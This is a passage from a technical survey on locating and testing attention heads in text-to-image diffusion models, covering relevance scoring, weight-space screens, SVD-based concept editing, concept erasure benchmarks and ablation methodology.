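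Park and colleagues tested only U-Nets. In Stable Diffusion XL, which has 1,300 heads, a sofa vanished after they weakened the 211 heads most relevant to Furniture. When they started with the least relevant heads instead, the sofa remained until they had weakened 711. The procedure doesn't require a U-Net, but in a PixArt-style transformer the words would have to pass through the model's MLP before multiplication by $W_K$. Most of the computation goes into generating 2,100 images, and it could probably be reduced. When Park and colleagues computed separate vectors for each of the 50 steps, the vectors clustered by concept and hardly differed between steps, so sampling a few steps per image should give nearly the same ranking.

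The ranking also slightly improves the older heat maps. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared DAAM, which sums over all 128 heads, with an average over the 30 heads most relevant to Animals. On 100 images of animals, overlap with the true outline was 75.4 percent for DAAM, 77.7 percent for the 30 most relevant heads and 61.7 percent for the 30 least relevant. The gap between the most and least relevant heads is better evidence for the ranking than the gain over DAAM, because the number 30 was chosen on the same 100 images, and averaging 20 or 40 heads at the same threshold gave 70.0 and 74.1 percent, both below DAAM.

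### The attention synopsis

Wang and colleagues needed to find heads whose attention depends on the part of the image, such as one that connects the square's patches with the word "above". Their attention synopsis sorts both image tokens and text tokens into categories, so it shows which part of the image is attending.

First they generate images for a prompt and save all the cross-attention weights. A simple image-processing program then finds the square, triangle, circle and background in each finished image and shrinks these regions to the 8 by 8 grid of image tokens. On the text side, they group the words of the prompt into categories such as shape words, colour words and relation words. Let $m_i$ mark the image tokens that belong to a region and $u_j$ the text tokens that belong to a word category. The score of a head at one step is

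$$S_{\ell,t,h}=\sum_{i,j}A^{(\ell,t,h)}_{ij}\,m_i\,u_j .$$

Finally, averaging over the steps gives one number per head for each pairing of region and words. The numbers for a pairing fit in a grid of layers by heads, where a head that specialises in that pairing appears as a bright cell.

For example, in the toy head from the first section, the top patch gave "above" a weight of 0.67 and the bottom patch gave it 0.16. If the square ends up at the top and the circle at the bottom, the synopsis entries for "above" are 0.67 for square patches and 0.16 for circle patches. An average over the whole image would be 0.42 and would hide this difference.

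With marks of 0 and 1, the score is a sum of attention weights, so a larger region or a longer phrase ("to the upper left of" rather than "above") scores higher even when the individual weights are the same. Dividing by the number of image tokens in the region corrects for region size. Comparing heads only within one pairing avoids both problems.

The choice between mean and maximum over the steps affects which heads rank highest. Suppose one head gives a pairing 0.7 in five of 14 steps and nothing in the others, and a second head gives it 0.3 throughout. The second head ranks higher by the mean (0.30 against 0.25), but the first ranks higher by the maximum (0.7 against 0.3). Wang and colleagues use the mean for their main results because the maps usually change smoothly over time, but they also computed the maximum, which requires no extra images.

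The regions come from the finished image, but the method applies them to every step, including the first, when the image is still noise. This helps find heads that lay out the scene, because attention at the first step that matches the square's final position can't be a response to a visible square. At late steps, the same match is weaker evidence, because the head may be following an object that other heads have put there.

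The synopsis takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues generated 49 images for each of 96 prompts, which gave about 19 million tables of attention weights. The method also needs images in which a program can reliably find the objects, which is easy for two coloured shapes on a grey background and harder for photographs.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes each text token carries the meaning of the word it came from. This worked in the model trained on random word vectors, where the grid for the first object and the relation words had one bright cell, L2H8. In the model trained with T5, the grid had no clear pattern, because the encoder had already mixed the relation into the tokens of other words and the image tokens read it there. An empty grid may therefore mean that the researcher pooled over the wrong words, so it doesn't show that no head handles the relation.

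### Screening heads from their weights

The last method doesn't require generating images. In a model that adds position vectors to its image tokens, part of each attention score depends only on the weights, the position vector and the word. Wang and colleagues compute this part for every head and check whether it has the shape a relation word should produce.

Let $p_s$ be the position vector of image position $s$, and $v_r$ a vector for the relation $r$, such as "above", after the model's MLP. For each head the map is

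$$\Phi_r(s)=(p_s W_Q)(v_r W_K)^T .$$

The comparison is with an ideal gradient, a ramp that rises evenly in the direction of the relation. With coordinates $x$ and $y$ running from −1 to 1 across the image, and a unit vector $d_r=(d_x,d_y)$ pointing in the direction of the relation, the ramp is

$$T_r(x,y)=d_x\,x+d_y\,y .$$

The coordinate $y$ increases downwards, so "above" has the direction (0, −1) and its ramp is highest at the top. After subtracting the mean from both the map and the ramp (written with a bar), Wang and colleagues compute three scores:

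$$\text{cosine}=\frac{\langle\bar\Phi_r,\bar T_r\rangle}{\|\bar\Phi_r\|\,\|\bar T_r\|},\qquad \text{projection}=\frac{\langle\bar\Phi_r,\bar T_r\rangle}{\|\bar T_r\|},\qquad \text{energy}=\|\bar\Phi_r\| .$$

The projection is the product of the cosine, which measures only whether the map has the right shape, and the energy, which measures only how strongly the map varies over the image. The table gives these quantities for four invented heads and the word "above", on a canvas with three positions. The ramp for "above" is (1, 0, −1) from top to bottom.

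| Head's map for "above" | Scores at top, middle, bottom | Cosine | Projection | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ramp | 5, 3, 1 | 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Faint ramp | 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Reversed ramp | 1, 3, 5 | −1 | −2.83 | 2.83 |
| Middle band | 1, 4, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.45 |

Ranking by cosine alone would favor the faint ramp, which has a perfect shape but score differences of 0.1 that barely affect the softmax. Energy has the opposite problem, since it would favor the middle band, which is strong but has the wrong shape. The projection avoids both errors. Wang and colleagues report it for their T5 and CLIP models and for the pretrained PixArt-Σ, although their written procedure ranks heads by cosine. Heads with large negative projections are also worth keeping, because in their CLIP model the two heads that stood out had opposite signs, and removing either one damaged the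 layout.

They average the score over the eight relations to get one number per head. This removes heads that attend to one part of the canvas regardless of the text. A head that always attends to the top has a cosine of 1 for "above" and −1 for "below", so the two cancel. But averaging also lowers the scores of heads that handle only some relations or one direction. A head that gets only the vertical part of every relation right has a cosine of 1 for "above" and "below", 0 for "left" and "right", and 0.71 for the four diagonals, which averages to 0.60. A head that works only for "left" would average about 0.13 and be left off the list. Looking at the eight scores separately would reveal these heads without further computation.

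How to obtain $v_r$ depends on the text encoder. With random word vectors, $v_r$ can be the vector of the word "above" itself. With T5 and CLIP, Wang and colleagues use the relation part that they separate out from a shape word's vectors after the MLP, as in the previous section. This let them find a candidate head in the T5 model, where the synopsis had shown nothing clear. Relation vectors from any other source would also work. Wang and colleagues suggest sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to split vectors into many parts, only a few of which are active at once.

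For the largest model, the whole screen consists of 1,152 maps of 64 numbers each, one for every combination of 144 heads and 8 relations. Wang and colleagues call it orders of magnitude faster than methods that generate images.

The screen is fast because it uses the first-order approximation from the previous section, so it will miss a head that responds to the output of earlier heads. It also leaves out the rest of the prompt. If another word has the same ramp in the same head, the two compete in the softmax and the actual attention may be nearly flat. The screen finds only the shape that the researcher has specified. A straight ramp suits "above" and "left of", but "between" or "inside" would need a different template, and a colour has no expected position. The method also currently needs explicit position vectors.

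### Choosing a method

If the question is how a model places objects, and the model adds position vectors to its image tokens, the weight-space screen is the best starting point because it covers every head very quickly. A small synopsis with a few prompts can then show whether the same heads come up. Agreement between the two is stronger evidence than a high score in either, since the screen uses no images and the synopsis doesn't use the weights directly. A synopsis is still worthwhile if the screen finds nothing, because the relevant heads may be in later layers.

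Head relevance vectors are the natural choice for colours, materials and styles, which have no fixed place in the image. The images only have to be generated once, and the vectors cover every concept on the list. Per-head heat maps are enough for studying a single failed image, for example to find which heads attend to "red" on the wrong object.

If the text encoder mixes context into its tokens, it is best to find out first which tokens carry the information. One way is to mask each text token in turn and check which property of the image degrades, which takes one batch of images per token. Without this step, someone using either the synopsis or the relevance vectors may look for a relation or a colour in a word that the model barely uses.

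Joint-attention models need a different starting point, although per-head maps and the synopsis can in principle be applied to their image-to-text block. In the one joint-attention model examined in *Seg4Diff* (2025), individual heads in layer 9 covered different parts of the same object, so ranking them by overlap with the whole object would underrate each one. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses linear probes instead of attention maps. These are small classifiers that use a single head's internal values to predict whether a concept is present. A successful probe shows that those values contain the information, but the rest of the model may not use it.

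None of these methods supplies a natural cut-off for the shortlist, but plotting the sorted scores helps. A few isolated high values are a good sign, while a smooth decline suggests that many heads contribute or that the score measures something else. Whatever the cut-off, the researcher should also draw an equal number of heads at random from the same layers as a control group. The copper example showed that a random order can come close to a careful ranking on a single concept, so without this control the researcher can't tell the effect of removing the shortlisted heads from the effect of removing any heads.

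## Reading what a head writes into the image

Attention maps show which heads attend to a word. What a head does with the word depends on its value-output part, the product $W_V W_O$. Bae and colleagues split this product into simple pieces for every cross-attention head of Stable Diffusion and looked for the pieces that respond to a given concept, such as a painter's style.

### Splitting the map into directions

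The tool is singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix as a sum of very simple maps:

$$W_V W_O=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^T,\qquad c\,W_V W_O=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,(c\cdot u_i)\,v_i^T .$$

Each term takes the component of the text vector $c$ along $u_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and adds that much of $v_i$ to the output. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026), which decomposes the heads of CLIP's image encoder in this way, describes $u_i$ as the direction a head reads from and $v_i$ as the direction it writes to. The $u_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the $v_i$. The number of terms $r$ is at most the width of the head, which is 64 in Stable Diffusion 2.1. From here on, "direction" means one such term, with its reading direction $u_i$, writing direction $v_i$ and strength $\sigma_i$.

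A direction has no fixed sign, because reversing both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the term unchanged. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) therefore uses absolute values to measure how much of a word lies along a singular vector. Text vectors that point in opposite directions along $u_i$ make the head write opposite vectors, so one direction can serve two contrasting concepts, and removing that direction removes both concepts.

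### Scoring heads and directions

Bae and colleagues start from a pair of prompts that differ in one concept, for example "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". They encode both and average the token vectors of each prompt, which gives $\bar c_{\text{base}}$ and $\bar c_{\text{concept}}$. Each direction of each head then gets a number, and the numbers of one head together give the head's score:

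$$\Delta s_i=\sigma_i\,(\bar c_{\text{concept}}-\bar c_{\text{base}})\cdot u_i,\qquad \rho=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \Delta s_i^2}.$$

A head with a large $\rho$ responds strongly to the difference between the prompts. To choose directions, Bae and colleagues ignore the head scores and rank all directions of all heads by $|\Delta s_i|$, since a head with a low total may still have one direction that matters. They take the top few percent as the set $S_c$ for the concept $c$ and rescale only those:

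$$\widetilde W = W_V W_O+(\alpha-1)\sum_{i\in S_c}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^T .$$

As with whole heads, $\alpha=0$ removes the chosen directions and $\alpha>1$ strengthens them. The edit doesn't change the attention weights directly, though they may shift later as the image changes.

Suppose a head has two directions, the first with $u_1=(1,0)$, $\sigma_1=4$ and $v_1=(1,0)$, and the second with $u_2=(0,1)$, $\sigma_2=1$ and $v_2=(0,1)$. If "a mountain" has the average vector (0.5, 0.2) and the Van Gogh prompt has (0.6, 1.2), the difference is (0.1, 1.0). The first direction scores $4\times0.1=0.4$ and the second scores $1\times1.0=1.0$, so the second ranks higher for this concept although its singular value is a quarter as large. The head's score is $\sqrt{0.16+1}=1.08$.

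| | Output for "a mountain" | Output for the Van Gogh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original head | (2.0, 0.2) | (2.4, 1.2) |
| Second direction removed | (2.0, 0) | (2.4, 0) |
| Second direction doubled | (2.0, 0.4) | (2.4, 2.4) |
| Whole head removed | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Removing the second direction makes the two outputs nearly alike but keeps most of what the head writes for a plain mountain. Removing the whole head also removes the 2.0 that the plain prompt relied on.

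Bae and colleagues looked at real heads that scored high for Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso alike and found that, as in the example, the directions with large contributions were spread over the whole range of singular values. Keeping only the few directions with the largest singular values in each head, a common shortcut in work on language models, could therefore discard the ones that carry a style.

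### What scaling the directions does to images

Bae and colleagues compared two interventions in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has 195 cross-attention heads with 64 directions each. One scaled the top 10 percent of directions, regardless of which heads they were in, and the other scaled the complete output of the top 10 percent of heads. Both scaled about 1,250 directions, so the comparison mainly tests whether a concept fills whole heads or is spread thinly over many. Bae and colleagues conclude from the sample images that concepts occupy particular directions within heads, but they give no measurement for this comparison, and the images come from a small number of prompts.

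They also ran the model with everything in the value-output matrices set to zero except the selected directions. The images for painters' styles showed patterns of the style without a scene, and those for neon light showed glowing outlines. For nudity, the selected directions produced complete human figures with some of their surroundings, so content concepts seem harder than styles to separate from the rest of the picture.

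Conversely, removing the top 15 to 20 percent of directions was enough to delete a concept while the rest of the image stayed recognisable. Removing more than 30 percent could harm image quality in general. A fifth of all directions is a large share of what cross-attention can write. Bae and colleagues report no control in which they removed an equal number of random directions, so they can't rule out that part of the effect came from weakening the text's influence overall.

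Two of their other checks are weaker than they look. The heads' outputs for base and concept prompts formed separate clusters, which overlapped after they removed the top 10 percent of directions. This was almost guaranteed, because they had chosen those directions for separating the two prompts. In the second check, they projected the difference vector onto the selected reading directions of the two top heads for nudity and compared the result with all 49,408 word pieces in CLIP's vocabulary. Words for nudity were closest, but the difference vector already points towards such words before the projection, so the test needs a comparison with other directions of the same heads.

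#### Shared directions between related concepts

The sets of directions for different concepts overlapped little. The clearest exception was related styles, such as Van Gogh's and Monet's. If two painters' styles share directions, deleting the directions for one should also make the model worse at producing the other.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, address this problem with a related edit in Stable Diffusion 1.4. An earlier method, AdaVD, removes from each token's value vector the component that points along the target concept's value vector $t$. Upman and colleagues argue that $t$ also contains material that the target shares with its neighbours, such as brushwork in the case of painters. They record the value vectors of concepts that should survive and use them to turn $t$ away from the shared part:

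$$d=\Big(\tfrac1M B^T B+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t ,$$

where the $M$ rows of $B$ are the vectors to protect and $\gamma$ is a positive number. Suppose $t=(1,1)$, with shared brushwork on the first axis and the target's own features on the second. If the protected concepts have an average squared size of 3 on the first axis and 0 on the second, and $\gamma=1$, then $d=(1/4,\,1)$. The edit now removes mostly what is particular to the target.

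They measured damage by FID, here the distance between the edited model's images and the original model's. When they erased Van Gogh, the FID for Caravaggio was 4.80, against 6.84 with AdaVD. For Monet it was 2.44 against 2.66, but for Andy Warhol it was slightly worse, at 8.59 against 8.36. They erased Van Gogh a little more strongly than AdaVD did, but when they erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, Mickey was erased less completely than with AdaVD. These results fit Bae and colleagues' finding of shared directions, since removing a raw concept vector also removes what it shares with other concepts.

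#### Removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4

The only large quantitative test in Bae and colleagues' paper is of nudity removal. They set the top 20 percent of nudity-related directions to zero and ran benchmarks of adversarial prompts, which are written to elicit content that a model should not draw. A detector measured the share of prompts that still produced nudity. The table compares the result with two existing methods: RECE, which changes the weights by a direct calculation, and the strong setting of SLD, which steers away from unsafe content during generation.

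| Benchmark | Unmodified model | Directions removed | RECE | SLD, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell (16-token version) | 97.89% | 41.05% | 10.53% | 18.95% |
| I2P | 25.03% | 4.24% | 4.24% | 2.33% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 68.10% | 17.60% | 25.00% | 7.70% |
| P4D | 69.76% | 18.54% | 21.46% | 11.71% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 50.70% | 8.45% | 9.15% | 7.04% |

Removing the directions cut the detection rate on all five benchmarks, so the directions affect this content. The strong setting of SLD still did better on all five, and RECE did much better on Ring-A-Bell. The method may have done poorly on Ring-A-Bell because Bae and colleagues chose the directions from prompts that differ in an explicit concept, and a prompt that produces the same content in an unusual way may depend on lower-ranked directions.

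A method can get the best detection rate by damaging every image, so Bae and colleagues also generated images for 1,000 ordinary captions and measured how well each image matched its caption. They describe their balance between removal and quality as competitive, a more modest result than the best removal rate would have been.

### What the scores leave out

The writing directions are orthonormal, so the head score $\rho$ equals the length of $(\bar c_{\text{concept}}-\bar c_{\text{base}})W_V W_O$ and can be computed without an SVD. Because $W_V W_O$ is a linear map, applying it to an average of tokens gives the average of the outputs. So if every image patch attended equally to every token, $\rho$ would be the size of the change in the head's output when the concept tokens replace the base tokens.

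Trained heads give the same word different amounts of attention. Suppose the difference between a head's outputs for "Van Gogh" and for a neutral word has length 2 in one head and 0.5 in another. If the image patches give the word a weight of 0.01 in the first head and 0.6 in the second, the actual differences are 0.02 and 0.30. Including attention reverses the ranking, so a shortlist that leaves it out includes the first head for a word it hardly attends to. Gentile and colleagues give the same caution for their image encoder, where a direction's actual contribution depends on the attention scores and on how well the input lines up with the reading direction.

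Averaging over tokens is a bigger problem for studying binding. "A red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle" contain the same words, so if the encoder added no context, their averages would be identical and every head would score zero. A contextual encoder makes the averages differ somewhat, but the score doesn't identify which token carried the difference. The method therefore suits attribute retrieval, which concerns which heads can write "red" at all, but is of little use for determining whether the red goes to the square.

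Stable Diffusion also pads every prompt to 77 tokens. If the average includes all of them, a short style phrase contributes little through its own tokens, and much of the difference comes from information the encoder has spread into the end markers and padding. Whether this is a problem depends on whether the image patches attend to those tokens, and checking that again requires the attention weights.

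Some heads may score high for every concept simply because their matrices are large. Bae and colleagues found that the same heads scored high for three painters, which could mean that those heads specialise in style or only that their matrices are large. A researcher can separate the two explanations by scoring the heads on unrelated prompt pairs, such as "a cat" and "a dog", and dropping those that score highest every time.

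A single singular vector also may not correspond to a single concept, because singular vectors must be at right angles and the text vectors for, say, Van Gogh and Monet presumably are not. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) offers theory and toy-model evidence that singular vectors and concepts line up under certain conditions, but it covers the query-key part of a head, which sets the attention scores. Bae and colleagues partly avoid the problem by selecting sets of directions, though they note that the words closest to a set have a range of related meanings and don't pick out one concept. Since several concepts can share a head, a high score can't show that a head serves only the concept under study.

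### Including the attention weights

The obvious repair is to measure what the head adds to the image during generation, attention included. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, did this for whole layers of PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX. The contribution of text token $j$ to image token $i$ in one layer is

$$\text{cont}_{ij}=\Big\|\sum_{h}A^{(h)}_{ij}\,c_j W_V^{(h)}W_O^{(h)}\Big\| .$$

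They average this length over image tokens, prompts and random seeds, and pick the layers where the concept's tokens contribute most. Each token has its own score, which is zero if the token gets no attention. The length is taken after summing over heads, so two heads that write opposite vectors cancel. To rank single heads, one can compute $A^{(h)}_{ij}\|c_jW_V^{(h)}W_O^{(h)}\|$ for each, but these values do not add up to the layer's score.

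Zarei and colleagues tested the ranking by giving the chosen layers a neutral prompt ("a character" in place of "the Batman") and the other layers the original one. In PixArt-α, changing the prompt in four of the 28 layers removed the recognisable style of about 80 percent of the artists they tried, though Van Gogh's style needed around twelve. Changing the prompt in the best run of six neighbouring layers, found by trying every run, reduced a style similarity score from 0.848 to 0.767. Using their six top-ranked layers instead reduced the score to 0.778, and finding those layers took about 1/28 of the computation. The ranking is therefore a good guide to which layers matter, but it doesn't identify which of the 16 heads in a layer is responsible.

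A simpler variant records the cross-attention outputs instead of analyzing the weight matrices. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) generates images from pairs of prompts with and without a concept, averages each cross-attention layer's output over the image patches, and subtracts one average from the other. This gives one vector per layer and denoising step, which includes the effect of attention. During a later generation, the method measures how much of this vector is present at each patch and subtracts that amount. To see what the vectors mean, *CASteer* also replaces all cross-attention outputs with them, so that the image depends on the vectors alone. Bae and colleagues similarly ran the model on selected directions only.

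On I2P, with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Gaintseva and colleagues report that the detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 66 after RECE and 7 after their own method. Bae and colleagues tied with RECE on the same benchmark, which suggests that the measured vectors erase more than the directions chosen from the weights. The comparison is indirect because Bae and colleagues counted prompts instead of body parts. Gaintseva and colleagues also subtract twice the amount they measure, which reverses the concept's component instead of just removing it.

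To study individual heads, it would be useful to apply the same subtraction to each head's output separately. This gives a version of $\rho$ that uses real attention weights and does not average over tokens, but it requires generating images. The output must include the output matrix and any factor by which the layer multiplies the result before adding it to the residual stream, because a head with a large output before this scaling can still have little effect if the factor is small. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) includes both in its definition of a head's write.

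### Comparing outputs with concept vectors

Joint-attention models update their text tokens from layer to layer. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) uses this changing text stream to locate concepts in an image. The work used FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX that needs only a few denoising steps.

The user names some concepts, such as "dog", "grass" and "sky", and the T5 encoder turns each into a vector. These concept vectors pass through the model's layers beside the prompt, using the weights that the model applies to text. In every layer they attend to the image tokens and to one another. The image and prompt tokens don't attend to them, so the picture stays exactly as it was. Each layer then produces an output vector $o_x$ for every image token and $o_c$ for every concept, and the map is

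$$\phi=\operatorname{softmax}(o_x\,o_c^T),$$

with the softmax taken over the concepts for each image token. An image token whose output is most similar to that of "dog" counts as part of the dog. Helbling and colleagues average the maps of ten late layers.

They tested the maps on real photographs with hand-drawn outlines. They added noise to each photograph up to the middle of the noise schedule, passed it through the model and read off the maps. The table gives the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, in percent.

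| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC, one class per image | Pascal VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vectors, attention outputs (FLUX) | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |
| Attention weights (FLUX) | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
| DAAM (Stable Diffusion XL) | 64.56 | 55.95 | 10.97 |

The gap is widest when an image contains several classes, which is also when binding errors happen. However, Helbling and colleagues define their attention-weight maps using the text-to-image block of the joint attention table, where queries come from the prompt and keys from the image. Maps from the image-to-text block, which carries information from the prompt into the image, could do better or worse.

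In further runs on ImageNet-Segmentation, almost all of the improvement depended on letting the concept vectors collect information from the image. Comparing the value vectors of patches and concepts directly, without the attention step, gave an overlap of about 30 percent. The overlap was 35.72 percent when the concept vectors went through the layers without attending to anything, and 34.85 percent when they attended only to each other. Attending only to the image gave 61.96 percent, and attending to both the image and each other gave the full 71.04 percent.

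This limits what we can learn about heads from the maps. The output for "dog" and the output of a dog patch are similar because both are mixtures of much the same material, largely what the model has written at the dog's patches. A sharp map therefore shows that the layer represents a dog there, which is useful for checking a finished or half-finished picture. It doesn't show that the patch received "dog" from the prompt, and the method works equally well for concepts the prompt never mentions.

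Comparing output vectors can still help with single heads. A layer's output vector is its heads' outputs placed end to end, so the dot product $o_x\cdot o_c$ is a sum with one term per head. Helbling and colleagues report results by layer and find that later layers give better maps, but the same recorded vectors could be used to rank heads before the softmax.

### Value-side analysis of diffusion transformers

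Bae and colleagues' experiments all use U-Nets. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, argue that edits relying on a separate cross-attention step don't carry over effectively to joint attention, and they return to attention weights to score heads in FLUX. Other work from 2026 still analyzes values and outputs, but no longer relies on the model's weights alone.

Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Unified VLMs*, score each head by the length of the difference between its internal activations in the two passes of classifier-free guidance. One of the models they test is Muddit, which has a joint-attention backbone like that of Stable Diffusion 3. Over 500 prompts, the rankings of Muddit's heads were almost the same from prompt to prompt, with an average rank correlation of 0.975. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that sensitivity to the prompt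 is a lasting property of a head. But a ranking that hardly changes between prompts can't separate the heads that write colours from those that write styles. The score would be more useful as a baseline to subtract from a concept-specific score.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) carry out the thought experiment of Elhage and colleagues in FLUX.1-schnell. They hold the attention weights of one run fixed and replace each feed-forward network with a transcoder, a wide network trained to imitate it with only a few active features. The activation of a chosen feature then splits exactly into contributions from earlier features, including those that travel from text tokens to image tokens. This solves the problem of the changing text tokens, since the calculation follows a word's content through every layer that rewrites it. Each graph of these contributions covers one feature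 at one place, for one prompt and one denoising step, and takes about 40 minutes to compute on a high-end graphics processor. The links between features combine all heads of a layer, so isolating one head requires a further split.

For transformers with separate cross-attention, the original method should need only small changes. In PixArt-α, the text vectors must go through the model's MLP one token at a time before the averaging. One can then decompose all 448 heads without generating an image. One can also multiply a writing direction $v_i$ by the query matrix of any later head, which a U-Net doesn't always allow. A large result means what the earlier head writes can change what the later head attends to.

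## Testing a head by intervention

To test whether an image depends on a head, researchers change one part of the head's calculation while the model generates the image, then compare the result with the image that the unmodified model generates from the same noise. This test is needed because a head can attend strongly to a word and write a vector tied to a colour without the image depending on it. Another head may do the same job, or no later layer may use what the head writes.

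### One formula for the interventions

Li, Yang and colleagues write the common interventions as changes to a single formula for what an attention layer adds to the residual stream:

$$\Delta Z=\sum_h m^{(h)}\,\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^{(h)}K^{(h)T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+B^{(h)}\right)V'^{(h)} .$$

In a cross-attention layer, $Q$ has one row per image token and $K$ has one row per text token. $V'$ also has one row per text token, which holds $c_jW_VW_O$ or the researcher's replacement for it. The unmodified model has $m=1$, $B=0$ and $V'=V$ in every head.

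The first section compared two ways of removing a word. Adding a large negative number to the word's column of $B$ removes it before the softmax, so its weight goes to the other words. Setting its row of $V'$ to zero removes it after the softmax. Setting $m$ to zero removes the head's output for every word.

The toy head from that section shows how much these can differ. Suppose "square" now writes (0, 1), so two words contribute. The table gives the results for the top image token.

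| Change | Weights on "above", "square", end marker | Head adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67, 0.16, 0.16 | (0.67, 0.16) |
| Row of $V'$ for "above" set to zero | 0.67, 0.16, 0.16 | (0, 0.16) |
| $B=-10$ for "above" | 0.00, 0.50, 0.50 | (0, 0.50) |
| $m=0$ | no longer matter | (0, 0) |
| All scores multiplied by a number near zero | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (0.33, 0.33) |

Blocking "above" with $B$ triples what the head writes for "square". If the picture then goes wrong, the cause may be either the missing word or the larger contribution from "square". Running the $V'$ version as well separates these two causes. The next section describes Wang and colleagues' ablations of L2H8 and L4H3, which remove what a head takes from chosen words and keep the rest of the head.

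The last row is easy to misread. In *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025), a study of diffusion models that neglect one of two concepts, ablating a head means multiplying its attention scores by a small factor before the softmax. The head then attends to all words about equally, but it still produces an output.

The choice of intervention matters in trained models. Li, Yang and colleagues picked the 50 heads of FLUX.1 whose attention is most concentrated on attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention than their content would explain. Penalising attention to the sinks lowered four quality and alignment scores by 0.19 percent on average, zeroing the sinks' values lowered them by 0.71 percent, and removing the 50 heads lowered them by 4.19 percent. Most of the drop from removing the heads therefore came from losing what they take from other tokens, so a drop after removing a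 head doesn't establish that the token it attends to most was responsible.

The formula also covers transplants. To transplant only the values of "red" from another prompt, a researcher replaces the word's row of $V'$. To transplant only its key, the researcher adds the difference between the new and old scores to the word's column of $B$. The apple experiment did not do these two transplants separately. A transplant, such as those Li, Li and colleagues did with heads in Qwen-Image, can show that a head's output is enough to change the picture, whereas removing a head can show only that the model needs it.

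### Removing the right numbers

Zeroing a head's block of columns after the attention layer's output matrix is a simple coding error that can make an ablation meaningless. That matrix mixes all the heads together, so zeroing the block afterwards removes part of every head's output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares this with zeroing the block before the matrix in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads. The effects of the two methods were essentially uncorrelated across heads (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Diffusion transformers have the same kind of output matrix, so the same mistake is easy to make there.

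Two simple checks catch many such errors. The first is to run the modified attention code with the intervention switched off and confirm that the output doesn't change. Wu and Summa (2026) did this with Stable Diffusion 3 in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, and 100 images matched the originals pixel for pixel. The second is to confirm that the intervention changes what it is meant to change. In their test, the share of attention going to the most-attended token in layer 12 fell from 9.47 percent to less than 0.001 percent.

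### Zero or mean

A head's output on a given input equals its average output over a set of reference inputs plus a deviation from that average. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for language models, replacing the output with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the average removes only the deviation. If later layers rely on the average, zeroing a head can damage every image even though the head carries nothing specific to the prompt.

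Replacing a head's output with zeros and replacing it with its mean sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, removing the five heads most important for a set of school maths problems lowered the score by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 points with means. The difference is well within the spread between runs.

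The researcher also has to decide what to average over. Averaging over image positions erases any spatial pattern, so for a head that places objects it is better to average over prompts, separately for each position, denoising step and guidance pass. The average favours no relation if all eight are equally common among the reference prompts. But if most of those prompts contain "above", the average still pushes the first object upwards, and the head will look unimportant for "above" prompts.

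### Denoising steps and later heads

The same head may do different things at different noise levels. *CAST* (2026) compared head activations between correct and incorrect images, using 64 images that FLUX.2-dev generated for each of ten hard prompts. Differences linked to spatial relations were strongest at step 3, the earliest step examined, while those linked to attributes became widespread from step 7. Many of the most sensitive heads were the same for both. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests intervening separately in early, middle and late steps. Li, Li and colleagues removed a quarter of Qwen-Image's heads during the late steps, which lowered its score by only 1.4 points on GenEval, a benchmark of 553 prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions, but those heads might still matter earlier. It also matters whether the intervention acts in one guidance pass or both,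 because guidance amplifies a change made only in the prompted pass.

Removing a head also changes the queries of every later head. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes an ablation that avoids this by reusing the attention weights from an unmodified run, as in the thought experiment of Elhage and colleagues. Any remaining damage comes from the missing content, because later heads attend to the same positions as before. In that study, ablation gave similar results with and without frozen weights. The results should differ for a head that marks positions for later heads, because the recorded weights already contain the correct layout. If the damage disappears when the weights are frozen, the head probably worked by steering later attention.

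### Seeds, controls and intervals

Generating images from the same starting noise with the unmodified and modified models makes a test more sensitive. Suppose the unmodified model gets 80 of 100 images right and the modified one gets 70. If the two sets of images were independent samples, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 10 percent of the time. When the starting noise is the same, the test counts only the images whose outcome changed. If 15 got worse and 5 got better, 20 fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about 4 percent of the time. This is McNemar's exact test, which *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) applies to head ablations in models that answer questions about images. Images from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts.

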